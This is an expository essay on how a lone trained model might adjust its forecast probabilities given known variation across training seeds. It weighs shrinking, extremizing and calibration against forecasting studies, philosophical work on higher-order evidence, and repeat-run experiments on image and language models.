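# How a single trained model should adjust its probabilities when it knows how much training runs vary

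## The question and the two opposed answers

Training a neural network involves chance. A program gives the network random starting weights (the numbers that training then adjusts) and shuffles the training data. One number, the seed, fixes these random choices. Training the same network on the same data with a different seed produces a sibling, a model of about the same quality that gives somewhat different probabilities for the same questions. Developers who have a dozen siblings can average the answers. A lone model, one trained without siblings, has only its own answer and perhaps an estimate of how much siblings tend to differ. Statisticians and forecasting researchers each have a standard way of correcting noisy judgments, and the two corrections go in opposite directions.

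Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a certain bill will become law by June. Bills of this sort pass 30% of the time. Retraining the model with a new seed would typically shift its answer by 0.5 in log-odds (defined below), giving a range of about 85% to 94%. In a noisier variant of the example, the typical shift is 1.0 and the range is 77% to 96%. If the model has all this information, should it lower the 90%, raise it, or leave it unchanged?

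### What a seed changes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same data, network architecture, code and training settings. They differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and how the text was grouped into the batches the model sees at each step. Apart from two outliers among the fifty, runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy, but they often disagreed on individual questions. A run's agreement with a reference run of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

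Those models are tiny by current standards. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models in the same family differ less across seeds, so the disagreement may shrink with scale. But it doesn't vanish quickly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order held constant.

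A model also can't easily work out whether it was lucky. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much run-to-run variation as varying both. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired each of ten seeds' starting weights with the other nine seeds' data orders, which took ninety more training runs. A seed's original performance predicted almost nothing about how its weights would do with another order, or its order with other weights, so the luck lay in the combination of the two.

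A bad draw can also be hard to detect during training. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, trained small networks to forecast rain and found that one seed was "an unusually poor draw" for forecasts three days ahead. Its training and validation losses (the error measures that developers watch during training) looked just like those of other seeds. Only a comparison with real rainfall showed that the network was overconfident at the higher probabilities of heavy rain.

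### The terms, with numbers

A credence is the probability that a model assigns to a statement or event, so the credence in the example is 90%. Fehlauer and colleagues treat a recipe as a distribution over models, one for each seed that developers might have used. The seed average is the mean credence across that distribution, and seed noise is the difference between a single model's credence and the seed average. If the seed average for the bill were 86%, the lone model's seed noise would be 4 percentage points. The lone model doesn't have access to the seed average, but it may have access to the cross-seed spread, which is the typical size of seed noise.

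Shared error, by contrast, comes from something all the siblings have in common. Suppose the training text ends just before the parliament changes its rules and makes such bills harder to pass. Every sibling will then give those bills too high a probability. If the siblings average 86% and only 76% of the bills pass, the ten-point gap is shared error. A thousand more training runs would not reveal it, because they would all produce models with the same error.

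The log-odds of a credence p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A credence of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20, and 30% has −0.85. The scale has no end points, which makes it convenient for describing noise. The same step in log-odds changes a percentage more in the middle of the range than near the ends. A step of 0.5 raises a credence of 50% to 62%, but a credence of 90% only to 94%.

The base rate is how often events of the relevant kind happen. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% came out "yes", close to the 30% of the running example. They graded the models with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between credences and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. A credence of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering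 50% to every question scores 0.25, and answering 28.5% to every one of these questions would score 0.204. Their model scored 0.186 before forecasting training and 0.165 after the best version of that training. Forecasting well therefore improves on knowing only the base rate by about 0.04, so a correction that lowers the score by even a few thousandths is worth making.

Credences are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that events given 90% happen 90% of the time. When Hamill's network gave a 90% chance of light rain half a day ahead, rain came about 90% of the time. When a cruder method that treated successive hours as independent gave 90%, rain came 77% of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain every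 day, in a place where it rains on 25% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

### The case for shrinking

The argument for lowering the 90% is the one teachers use for exam scores. The tutorial *Regression Toward the Mean* considers someone who scores 750 on a test. Few people are good enough to score 750 despite bad luck, so someone with that score more likely than not had good luck and will probably do a little worse next time. OnlineStatBook's textbook chapter *Regression Toward the Mean* gives the general rule that the best prediction for the second score lies between the first score and the average. The more chance affects the scores, the closer the prediction should be to the average.

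The seed plays the same role as luck on the day. Some of the questions that a model answers at 90% have a seed average of 85%, so the seed pushed the answer up, while others have a seed average of 95%, so the seed pushed it down. If the 85% questions are more common, as one would expect when the base rate is only 30%, then the seed raised the 90% answers on average, and models trained with other seeds would on average give lower ones. Shrinking allows for this by moving the credence toward the base rate or another stated centre. The argument depends on the 85% questions being more common, which might not be true of a set of questions with mostly near-certain answers.

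*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) gives the general principle that the less accurate a prediction is expected to be, the closer it should be to what one would predict without the specific evidence. Participants in the study mostly ignored this principle. One group learned that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, while another group heard the reverse. Both then read a sketch of a man called Dick that contained nothing useful about his job. The median probability that Dick was an engineer was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% in the first and 70% in the second.

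A model could make the same mistake, and shrinking its probabilities toward the base rate would then correct it. But training may already have taught the model to stay near the base rate when the evidence is thin, in which case shrinking them further would count the base rate twice.

### The case for extremizing

Forecasting researchers came to the opposite advice by scoring crowds. Baron and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people to give probabilities for international events, averaged the answers, and then transformed each average p with the formula

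t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a = 1, the formula leaves the average unchanged. When a is above 1, it moves the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In log-odds, the formula multiplies the average by a. On 80 questions with two possible answers, the best value of a was 2.43 for the average of self-described experts and 3.08 for the average of everyone else. The transformation cut the Brier score by 21% for the experts and 29% for the others. Baron and colleagues chose a on the same questions they scored, which somewhat overstates the improvement, though leaving out any one question barely changed the best value.

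Moving averaged machine forecasts away from 50% can improve them too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model ten times on each question and combines the answers. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3, about 1.73, improved the system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Its developers took that factor from earlier theoretical work instead of tuning it to the test.

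In all these cases, though, the push is applied to an average. Averaging moves forecasts toward the middle and can pool evidence that no single forecaster had. A single model's forecast isn't an average, so success with crowds does not by itself justify pushing that forecast away from the middle.

"Outward" can also mean two different directions. To extremize usually means to move a forecast away from 50%, but Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, define it as moving away from the base rate. In their example, it rains on 20% of days in a region, so an average forecast of 30% already leans toward rain and should move up. The usual formula would instead push it down toward 0, and past the base rate if the push is strong enough. The two definitions agree on the direction for the bill at 90%, but would disagree for a bill at 40%. Here, "extremize" means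 to move away from the base rate, except where a source's own formula works from 50%.

### What happens to the 90%

Shrinking and extremizing both multiply the distance in log-odds between a credence and some centre by a factor, which is below 1 for shrinking and above 1 for extremizing. Baron and colleagues themselves mention later data in which a factor below 1 worked best, presumably because the judgments were much too extreme to begin with.

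The 90% credence is 3.04 above the 30% base rate in log-odds. Shrinking the credence toward the base rate gives 87% if nine tenths of this distance is kept, and 81% if three quarters is kept. These fractions are illustrative; the right one depends on the cross-seed spread and on how much the model's credences vary from question to question. The √3 rule instead raises the 90% credence to 98%, and the formula with a = 2.5 raises it to 99.6%.

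The remaining option is to leave the 90% unchanged. This is the best policy if the credences are already calibrated, even when the model knows how noisy they are. The table shows the average Brier score each policy would get on events to which the model first gave 90%, depending on how often those events happen.

| Events given 90% actually happen | Shrink to 81% | Leave at 90% | Extremize to 98% |
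|---|---|---|---|
| 77% of the time | 0.179 | 0.194 | 0.221 |
| 90% of the time | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| 97% of the time | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.029 |

The table does not include the spread of 0.5 or 1.0, which matters only to the extent that it helps determine which row the model is in.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried both corrections on a version of GPT-5.1 with access to news search, using about 1,600 questions. Shrinking improved the Brier score by 0.9%, while extremizing with the √3 factor worsened it by 1.7%. Averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%, but a single trained model can't average away noise that comes from training seeds. The result favours shrinking only weakly, because the noise came from running one trained model repeatedly, not from retraining it, and the centre was the mean of a cluster of related questions, including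 the event's own opposite, which is a poor substitute for a base rate. Shrinking the log-odds instead of the probabilities also made the score 2.3% worse.

### What the corrected number should estimate

The two rules differ partly because people want the corrected number to estimate different things. It might estimate the seed average, which is the average answer across every possible sibling model. It might instead estimate the credence that the training evidence supports, regardless of the siblings' answers. Baron and colleagues define the best probability similarly, as the product of a method that no other method using the same information could be expected to outscore. Such a probability need not be near 0 or 1, because the evidence may not settle the question. Or the number might estimate the frequency of the event given this model's output, such as the share of questions given 90% by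 this model that turn out "yes".

The seed average, the credence the evidence supports, and the frequency given the model's output can differ. Suppose the lone model gives 90% to each of 100 bills. Newspapers covered 60 of them closely, and for each of those the siblings also average 90% and the evidence supports 90%. The other 40 got little coverage. For each of those, the siblings average 75% but the evidence supports only 60%, because the recipe leads every sibling to give too much weight to party press releases. If bills pass at the rates the evidence supports, 54 of the well-covered bills and 24 of the others pass, for a total of 78. So for a single thinly covered bill, the seed average is 75%, the evidence supports 60%, and the frequency given an output of 90% is 78%. A model that recovered the seed average perfectly would still be 15 points too high on that bill.

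The overall frequency is the least ambitious of the three targets because it uses only the number the model produced. A model that could also tell the two kinds of bill apart would do better to use the frequency within each kind, 90% and 60%. But the overall frequency is the only one of the three that anyone can check by counting outcomes, and it is what matters to someone who must act on this model's 90% without a sibling model's answer. It is also a property of the individual model rather than the recipe, as Hamill's overconfident network shows. From here on, "corrected credence" means an estimate of this frequency unless the text names another target.

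## Whether a model should treat its own credence as an instrument reading

Asking how often bills pass when this model gives them a 90% chance means treating the 90% as an instrument reading. An outside observer can do this easily, but the model is in an odder position because it reached 90% by weighing the evidence about the bill, and if it looks at that evidence again, 90% still seems about right. Philosophers disagree over whether people may treat their own conclusions this way. Their cases involve drugged doctors and pilots short of oxygen, but the arguments apply to any reasoner that knows chance affected its judgment.

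### The thermometer view

In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) says that we treat a person as a thermometer when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, and asks whether we should treat ourselves the same way. White suggests, but does not defend, a rule that Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) discuss in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Under this rule, someone who concludes that a statement is true should give it a credence equal to the reliability they expected of themselves beforehand. Reliability here means a propensity to be right rather than a track record, since even a good thermometer can give a run of bad readings by chance. People who don't know how reliable they are should average over the possibilities, weighted by likelihood.

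A single trained model is like a thermometer from a factory whose products differ slightly. Until someone checks that thermometer against known temperatures, the best estimate of its reliability is the average for all the thermometers the factory makes. For a model, the factory is the training process, and the spread across seeds is one fact about it.

White's rule starts from a yes-or-no conclusion, so it has no use for the difference between a model's 70% and its 90%. Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), gives a rule that does. In Roush's example, a witness to a murder is 95% confident that John did it, then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. Roush's rule for the witness is

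P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z

If a reasoner has credence n in a claim q, and believes that the objective probability of q is z when its credence in q is n, it should change its credence to z. This argument relies on the Principal Principle, a standard rule in the philosophy of probability, under which a credence should match what one believes the objective probability to be. A witness breaks this rule by staying 95% confident in an identification while believing that identifications made with that confidence are right 70% of the time.

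Roush's rule conflicts with the idea that rational people always stand by their own credences. Roush keeps a weaker version, that noticing one's credence is 90% is not by itself a reason to change it. Information about reliability can be a reason to raise or lower it. If events the model gives 90% happen 77% of the time, the rule lowers the credence to 77%, and if they happen 97% of the time, it raises the credence to 97%.

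So the thermometer view permits a correction but doesn't in itself favour shrinking. The direction of the correction depends on z, which is not the same as the cross-seed spread. Two recipes could have the same spread of 0.5 in log-odds while their 90% answers come true at quite different rates.

A model may also be unsure of z. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability, in effect by taking a weighted average. A model that thought z was equally likely to be 77% or 90% would settle on 83.5%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the cause of the miscalibration doesn't affect how to correct for it, though it does matter for estimating z. A single model would therefore include both seed noise and shared error in the same z.

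### What a correct reasoner loses

The main objection to the view is that it can lower someone's confidence in an answer that is true and well supported. Sliwa and Horowitz describe Anton, an anaesthesiologist who correctly concludes from complex medical data that a patient needs dose B and not dose A. The data strongly support B. The hospital's chef then confesses to having slipped him mushrooms that leave doctors choosing the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken, because the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but Anton has no reason to suspect that. Under White's rule, his confidence in B drops to 60%.

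One response is that Anton should hold firm. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may reasonably keep a belief even when an equally capable person disagrees. Sliwa and Horowitz consider extending this view to Anton but find the result hard to accept, because he would have to tell the chef that his own confidence in dose B means he must be immune to the drug.

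Sliwa and Horowitz have their own objection to White's rule. Anna, in the next room, looks at the same data, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same story about mushrooms. Under White's rule, she should be 60% confident in A, and she is no less rational than Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz would instead apply the 60% to whichever dose the evidence favours, so Anna ought to be 60% confident in B. That seems a fair standard for judging Anna, but she can't follow it as an instruction, because she thinks the evidence favours A. A lone model that gives a bill 90% when the evidence supports 40% is in the same position. Their principle also gives the same 60% whether the evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. They defend this consequence, but a forecasting model that followed the principle would lose much of its information.

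Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, explains more exactly how someone who has reasoned correctly can lose accuracy by following a sensible policy. Aisha, a pilot, calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her evidence supports 99% confidence in this. She then realizes that at her altitude she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots in these conditions get such calculations right only half the time. Should she stay at 99% or drop to 50%?

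A credence of 99% is more accurate than 50% for someone who succeeds in adopting the credence that the evidence supports. A pilot who always does so will expect a Brier score of about 0.01, against 0.25 for one who says 50%. But Schoenfield distinguishes conforming to a plan from making it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, yet anyone who plans one will probably end up stuck at home. Likewise, pilots who plan to trust their calculations at high altitude will be 99% confident in the right answer half the time and 99% confident in the wrong one the other half, for an average Brier score of about 0.49. Planning to say 50% is much better, even though it makes Aisha less accurate on this occasion.

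The reasoning about hypoxia also applies to training seeds. Suppose half of a recipe's seeds produce models whose 90% answers come true 90% of the time, and the other half produce models whose 90% answers come true 77% of the time. Both kinds answer 90% equally often, and no model can tell which kind it is. Moving every 90% to 83.5% worsens the lucky models' Brier scores on those questions by about 0.004 and improves the unlucky models' scores by about 0.013. A lucky model that accepts the correction isn't making a mistake, since it would have had the same reasons to stay at 90% if it had been unlucky. As with Hamill's rain network, comparing answers with outcomes may be the only way to tell which kind a model is.

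A model can't find out how reliable it is just by reviewing its own past answers, and an example from Sliwa and Horowitz shows why. Suppose Anton stays highly confident about dose after dose. Judging by his own opinions, he has been right far more than 60% of the time, so he concludes that the mushrooms never affected him, though he has not independently checked a single dose. A model that marks its old forecasts with its current opinions would be doing the same thing, when it needs to check them against what happened to the bills.

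Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) raises a more technical problem. Suppose the pilot treats her own judgment of what the dials support as an instrument reading. Then the dials alone should leave her undecided, and only the dials together with her judgment should make her confident. But if she understands this, she can no longer judge that the dials alone support "enough fuel", which is what her judgment was supposed to report. Schoenfield attributes the problem to using rational support both as what the instrument measures and as the standard for using it. A lone model can avoid the problem by treating its credence as a reading of whether the bill will pass, which is another reason to aim for the frequency given its output rather than the credence the evidence supports.

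### Siblings that nobody trained

So far the model's doubts have come from information about its own reliability. They are hard to describe as disagreement with peers, because the models from other seeds that would have given other answers were never trained. Kelly raised a related problem in 2005, in a passage that Barnett and Li take as their starting point in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* (2016). Kelly wrote that whether anyone actually disagrees can be "an extremely contingent and fragile matter", and it may depend on things with no bearing on the truth. Here it would depend on whether the developer had the budget for ten more training runs, which is irrelevant to whether the bill will pass.

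Barnett and Li compare two cases of disagreement that never happened. In one, a tyrant who can see the future executes the thousand people who would have believed a proposition, leaving a thousand who all believe it is false. The survivors know what the tyrant did, so their agreement should not reassure them. In the other, someone merely realizes that an equally capable person could have disagreed. This is true of almost any belief, so if it were a reason to suspend judgment, people could hold very few opinions.

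Barnett and Li argue that whether a dissenting opinion should worry you depends on how you found it. Suppose a million people take a maths test and each gets 90% of such questions right. A teacher who looks for people who disagree with you on question 17 can easily list a hundred of them. That list should not worry you, but you should worry if you ask the person in the next seat and she disagrees. A sample of opinions is informative to the extent that an opinion's chance of being included doesn't depend on which way it goes. Someone who starts from their own answer and imagines the opposite has, like the teacher, selected an opinion because it disagrees.

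By this test, a model should give no weight to "another seed might have given 40%", because that is a mere possibility. A measured distribution over training runs passes the test because it includes both the seeds that would have agreed and those that would not, in their proper proportions. It would fail if developers had first deleted the runs whose answers they disliked, much as the tyrant did.

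Even so, a lone model has less information than the tyrant's survivors, who know which way the missing people would have gone. It has the typical distance between a seed's answer and the seed average, but not which side of the average its own answer is on. To work out the probability of each rival answer, it also needs to know how common different seed averages are. Suppose that all bills have a seed average of either 85% or 95%, that the 85% bills are three times as common, and that seed noise follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.5 in log-odds. Then an answer of 90% is about six times as likely to come from an 85% bill as from a 95% one, and siblings would on average give about 86%. That is information about this bill, and it doesn't depend on anyone having trained the siblings. But it only estimates the seed average, so it doesn't correct any error the siblings share.

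A model whose 90% credence already allows for its own reliability should not lower it further just because siblings might have disagreed. For comparison, Barnett and Li imagine a warehouse of coins, each with a proposition on one side and its negation on the other, and each more likely to land true side up. Suppose a coin lands true side up 75% of the time, flips are independent, and the proposition was as likely as not to begin with. After one flip lands on "true", the right credence is 75%. A second coin has a 37.5% chance of disagreeing. If it disagrees, the credence should fall to 50%, and if it agrees, the credence should rise to 90%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 75%, so the possibility of a second flip is no reason to change the credence.

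Training a sibling model would help because it would reveal the sibling's answer, but the original model would still need to know something about how the two models' errors are related. Roush gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill and get $45 and $43, each with 90% confidence. If each regards the other as equally reliable, and more likely right than wrong, their assessments contradict each other, because two different answers can't both be more likely right than wrong. Treating both friends as thermometers isn't enough to justify splitting the difference. They also need to know, for example, how often each is right when they disagree.

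### Counting the base rate twice

Roush also argues that, in the restaurant case, neither friend can cite their own arithmetic as an extra reason to prefer their own answer after hearing the other figure, because the arithmetic already went into the 90%. Base rates are evidence too, so if the model already took into account that only 30% of such bills pass when it arrived at 90%, using that fact again looks like the same mistake.

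Treating a model's credence as an instrument reading can count the base rate twice. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% after already taking into account a base rate of 30%. If someone treats that 90% as fresh evidence with odds of 9 to 1 and multiplies it by the base rate's odds of 3 to 7, the result is 27 to 7, or about 79%. The eleven-point drop comes entirely from counting the base rate twice.

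The opposite mistake is also possible. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, accuses the view that credence should match expected reliability of committing the base-rate fallacy, which means neglecting how common the event is to begin with. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the formula that avoids this. If an instrument reads only "yes" or "no", and is right with probability r whichever answer is true, then a "yes" should move a prior probability p to

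pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the instrument is no better than a coin toss, and the formula returns the prior, p. Someone who was 80% sure that a wall was red before looking at it, and then learns that their colour vision is worthless, should go back to 80% rather than 50%. If an instrument is right 80% of the time and gives a "yes" reading on a bill with a base rate of 30%, that reading supports a credence of 63%. The same reading would support 80% on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally common.

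Both mistakes come from being unclear about what the reading already contains. Roush's z avoids them if it is measured on the right questions. The share of bills that pass when this model gives 90% depends on how many bills pass in general, so z already includes the base rate and needs no further adjustment for it. A share measured on questions where half the answers are "yes" would need adjusting before it could be applied to bills.

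However, shrinking does not necessarily count the base rate twice, even when the model has already used it. Suppose a model weighs the evidence perfectly, including the base rate, but random variation from its seed then raises or lowers its log-odds. If lower credences are more common, which is an assumption behind the case for shrinking, an answer of 90% is more likely to have been raised than lowered. The model has already used the base rate to estimate whether the bill will pass, but shrinking uses it for a separate question, which way the seed moved the answer, and the 90% doesn't account for that.

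A second model might have the same accidents and spread, but learn during training to give less extreme answers wherever it would otherwise be overconfident. Its 90% would already allow for the accidents, so shrinking it toward 30% would correct for them twice. Sliwa and Horowitz report a similar observation by Katia Vavova about people. When evidence is messy, sensible people already expect to make mistakes and hold more moderate opinions, so learning that they are unreliable should change those opinions less. Someone who knows only the spread and the base rate can't tell the two models apart without statistically comparing their answers with outcomes.

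### Whether the correction needs correcting

The model making the correction came from the same training run as the credence it is correcting. If the random seed distorted its credence about the bill, the seed may also have distorted its estimate of its own reliability. The correction would then need its own correction, and so on, apparently without end.

Roush takes seriously the worry that the model must then correct its corrected credence, because the rule appears to require it. Suppose the model has been right 77% of the time when its credence was 90%, so it moves from 90% to 77%. It may not be right 77% of the time when its credence is 77%. Roush answers that the second correction involves a different question and needs different evidence, from cases in which the model first gave 90% and then corrected to 77%. Each further correction needs a narrower set of cases, and the data soon run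 out. The reasoner should then stop until more data arrive, as on any other question where all the available evidence has been taken into account.

The regress ends even sooner for a model with a fixed correction. Suppose the rule turns every 90% into 77%, and 77% of the cases that start at 90% come true. The cases that started at 90% and ended at 77% are all the cases that started at 90%, so a second correction would leave them at 77%.

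Applying the same doubt again without new evidence is harmful. Suppose the right correction for seed noise keeps three quarters of the distance in log-odds between the credence and the 30% base rate. Applied once, it lowers a credence of 90% to 81%. If the model then corrects the 81% for the same spread, its credence falls to 70%, then 61%, and eventually back to the base rate, discarding everything the model knew about the bill. Roush thinks chronic second-guessers make this mistake because they suppose that every round of doubt is about the same question.

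A different problem arises when the model judges the size of the correction for itself. A model trained from one seed might keep nine tenths of the distance and a model from another seed three quarters, which would turn the same 90% into 87% or 81%. Some variation is tolerable if both answers are better than the uncorrected credence. The problem is more serious if the models that are most overconfident about bills are also the most confident in their own reliability, since they would then correct themselves least. In the extreme case, where a reasoner has grounds to doubt all its reasoning at once, Sliwa and Horowitz see no satisfactory answer and suggest that there may be no fact about what it should believe.

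A single model is rarely in that extreme case. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* points out that one can treat some complex reasoning as an instrument reading without treating every inference that way. A forecast of a parliamentary vote depends on thousands of judgments that the training seed can tilt, but multiplying a number by three quarters doesn't involve such judgments. Suppose the three quarters comes from outcomes or from other people's measurements of the training recipe. If the model applies it once, the seed affects the corrected number only through the original 90%. New outcomes would then justify revising the factor, but not applying the old one again.

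## Finding the size of the seed noise without sibling models

Correcting a single model's 90% for seed noise requires knowing how large the noise is. The bill example used an assumed cross-seed spread of 0.5 or 1.0 in log-odds. A real figure would have to come from someone who trained the same recipe several times, from similarly built models that take less compute to train, or from a test on the single model itself. All three sources can be badly wrong, for different reasons.

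### Sixty thousand training runs

Small image classifiers train quickly enough that researchers can repeat the training tens of thousands of times, which makes the effect of a seed easier to see than in a language model. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training lasted 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training images, with 60,000 runs at each length, and runs of the same length differed only in their seed. After 64 passes, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

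The lucky runs produced models about as good as the rest. Jordan split the test images into two halves and ranked the runs by accuracy on the first half. On the second half, the top quarter were only 0.02 points better than average, and the run ranked first was no better than average.

This happened because a fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent across seeds. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one test image right and 60.7% got another right. If those errors were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two points. Each training run is therefore like a set of independent coin flips, one per image, each with its own bias. Such flips would make accuracy vary by 0.145 points between runs, which is nearly all of the 0.149 that Jordan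 observed.

To find out how much the runs differ in real quality, Jordan split the expected variance into two parts:

variance of test accuracy = (1 − 1/n) × variance of true accuracy + (1/n) × average variance on one image

Here n is the number of test images, and true accuracy means accuracy on the unlimited supply of similar images that the test set was drawn from. Only the second part shrinks as the test set grows. Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

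For yes-or-no questions, the error rate alone is enough to predict the variance. The shortcut assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, in the sense that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021: where 30% of runs answer "yes", the right answer is "yes" 30% of the time. Suppose a share q of runs answer "yes" to some question. A run is then wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), since it can say "yes" when the truth is "no" or the reverse. The variance of that error across runs is q(1 − q), which is half as much. If true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the error rate on n questions is therefore about

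error / (2n)

A recipe that gets 20% of 1,000 questions wrong should produce scores with a standard deviation of one percentage point, even if all its seeds are equally good. Jordan tested the formula on 511 yes-or-no tasks, made by grouping the ten classes in different ways, and found an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Networks trained with different ordinary seeds are nearly the same in quality but give different answers on many images. When Jordan trained networks for 128 passes, two with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images, or 519 in 10,000. A standard deviation of 0.033 points in true accuracy is only about 3 images in 10,000. Changing a single starting weight by a tenth of a percent caused 5.14% disagreement, almost as much as a new seed.

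The table shows some exceptions. Its last two rows are for BERT-Base and BERT-Large, which are older language models. Jordan fine-tuned each one (trained it further on a narrow task) 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. ImageNet is a larger photograph collection.

| Model | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
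|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet network | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Fine-tuning BERT-Large is known to be unstable, and some seeds produce better models than others. Seeds also differ in quality when the test data differ in kind from the training data. The ImageNet networks had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Forecasting questions concern events after the training text ends, so they may be more like the sketches than the photographs. If so, seeds of a forecasting model could differ in quality by more than Jordan's main result suggests.

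### Tilt and question-by-question deviations

Seed noise in a forecasting model also has two parts, a tilt and deviations. A seed's tilt shifts a whole group of answers the same way, for example by making the model 0.3 too high in log-odds on every bill. The deviations are the remaining noise, which varies from question to question and averages to zero. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 for tilts and 0.4 for deviations, the cross-seed spread is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, as in the bill example.

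A model with a record of outcomes can correct its tilt. If its Brier score is about 0.165, like that of the trained forecaster of Turtel and colleagues, a tilt of 0.3 raises its average credence by about five percentage points. Over 400 resolved questions, chance alone would typically separate the average credence from the share of "yes" outcomes by two points, so a five-point gap is fairly good evidence of a tilt. Over 100 questions, chance would typically produce a four-point gap, so the tilt would be hard to see. The gap also includes any shared error that raises or lowers every answer, and the same correction removes that error.

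The deviations are harder to estimate. One bill's outcome is very weak evidence of whether its 90% should have been 86%, and the next bill has its own deviation. With enough outcomes, a model can learn that its 90% answers are too high on average, but not which of them the seed raised. Once a model has removed its tilt, it should use a spread of 0.4 rather than 0.5 in any further correction, or it will correct for the tilt twice.

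Tilts can be large even when runs differ little in accuracy, because a seed that leans toward "yes" gains on some questions and loses on others. Anyone with repeat runs can measure the tilt, because Jordan's method of separating the two parts of the variance works for any numerical quantity. They can average each run's log-odds over, say, 500 questions. With a spread of 0.5 and no tilt, those averages would differ between runs by about 0.02, so a much larger difference would indicate tilt.

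Large tilts do occur in language models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. Much of the drop came from logic problems whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". In one comparison, changing the seed cut accuracy on the "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, while results for the other two answers stayed the same. They conclude that the model could still reason but had shifted from answering "true" by default toward answering "unknown". A few dozen outcomes would have been enough to reveal a tilt that large.

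### Repeat runs of language models

Published repeat runs of a lone model's own recipe are the most direct evidence of how much its training runs vary, but few sets exist. Besides their own fifty runs, van der Wal and colleagues list 25 runs of BERT, ten of GPT-2 across two sizes, and ten of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose intermediate checkpoints remain unpublished. The two outliers among the fifty runs were both at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and their loss spiked suddenly during training. A developer can check a single run's training log for such spikes, but their absence is only mildly reassuring, since Hamill's unlucky rain network had an ordinary-looking loss.

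Published figures are rarely in the right units. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models chose the same answer, but two models can do so with credences of 55% and 95%. Correlating the models' probabilities doesn't solve the problem because, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, two models that rank everything alike can correlate almost perfectly even when one is much more confident. They instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question with a credence near p, the average divergence between siblings is roughly p(1 − p) times the square of the spread in log-odds. At 90%, a divergence of 0.0225 would mean a spread of about 0.5.

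Their results are also a reason not to use one spread for every question. Siblings came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they were further apart after training than before it, when all of them gave nearly uniform probabilities. If forecasts behave like these next-word predictions, which is only a guess, a question about an obscure provincial assembly will have a larger spread than one about the US Senate.

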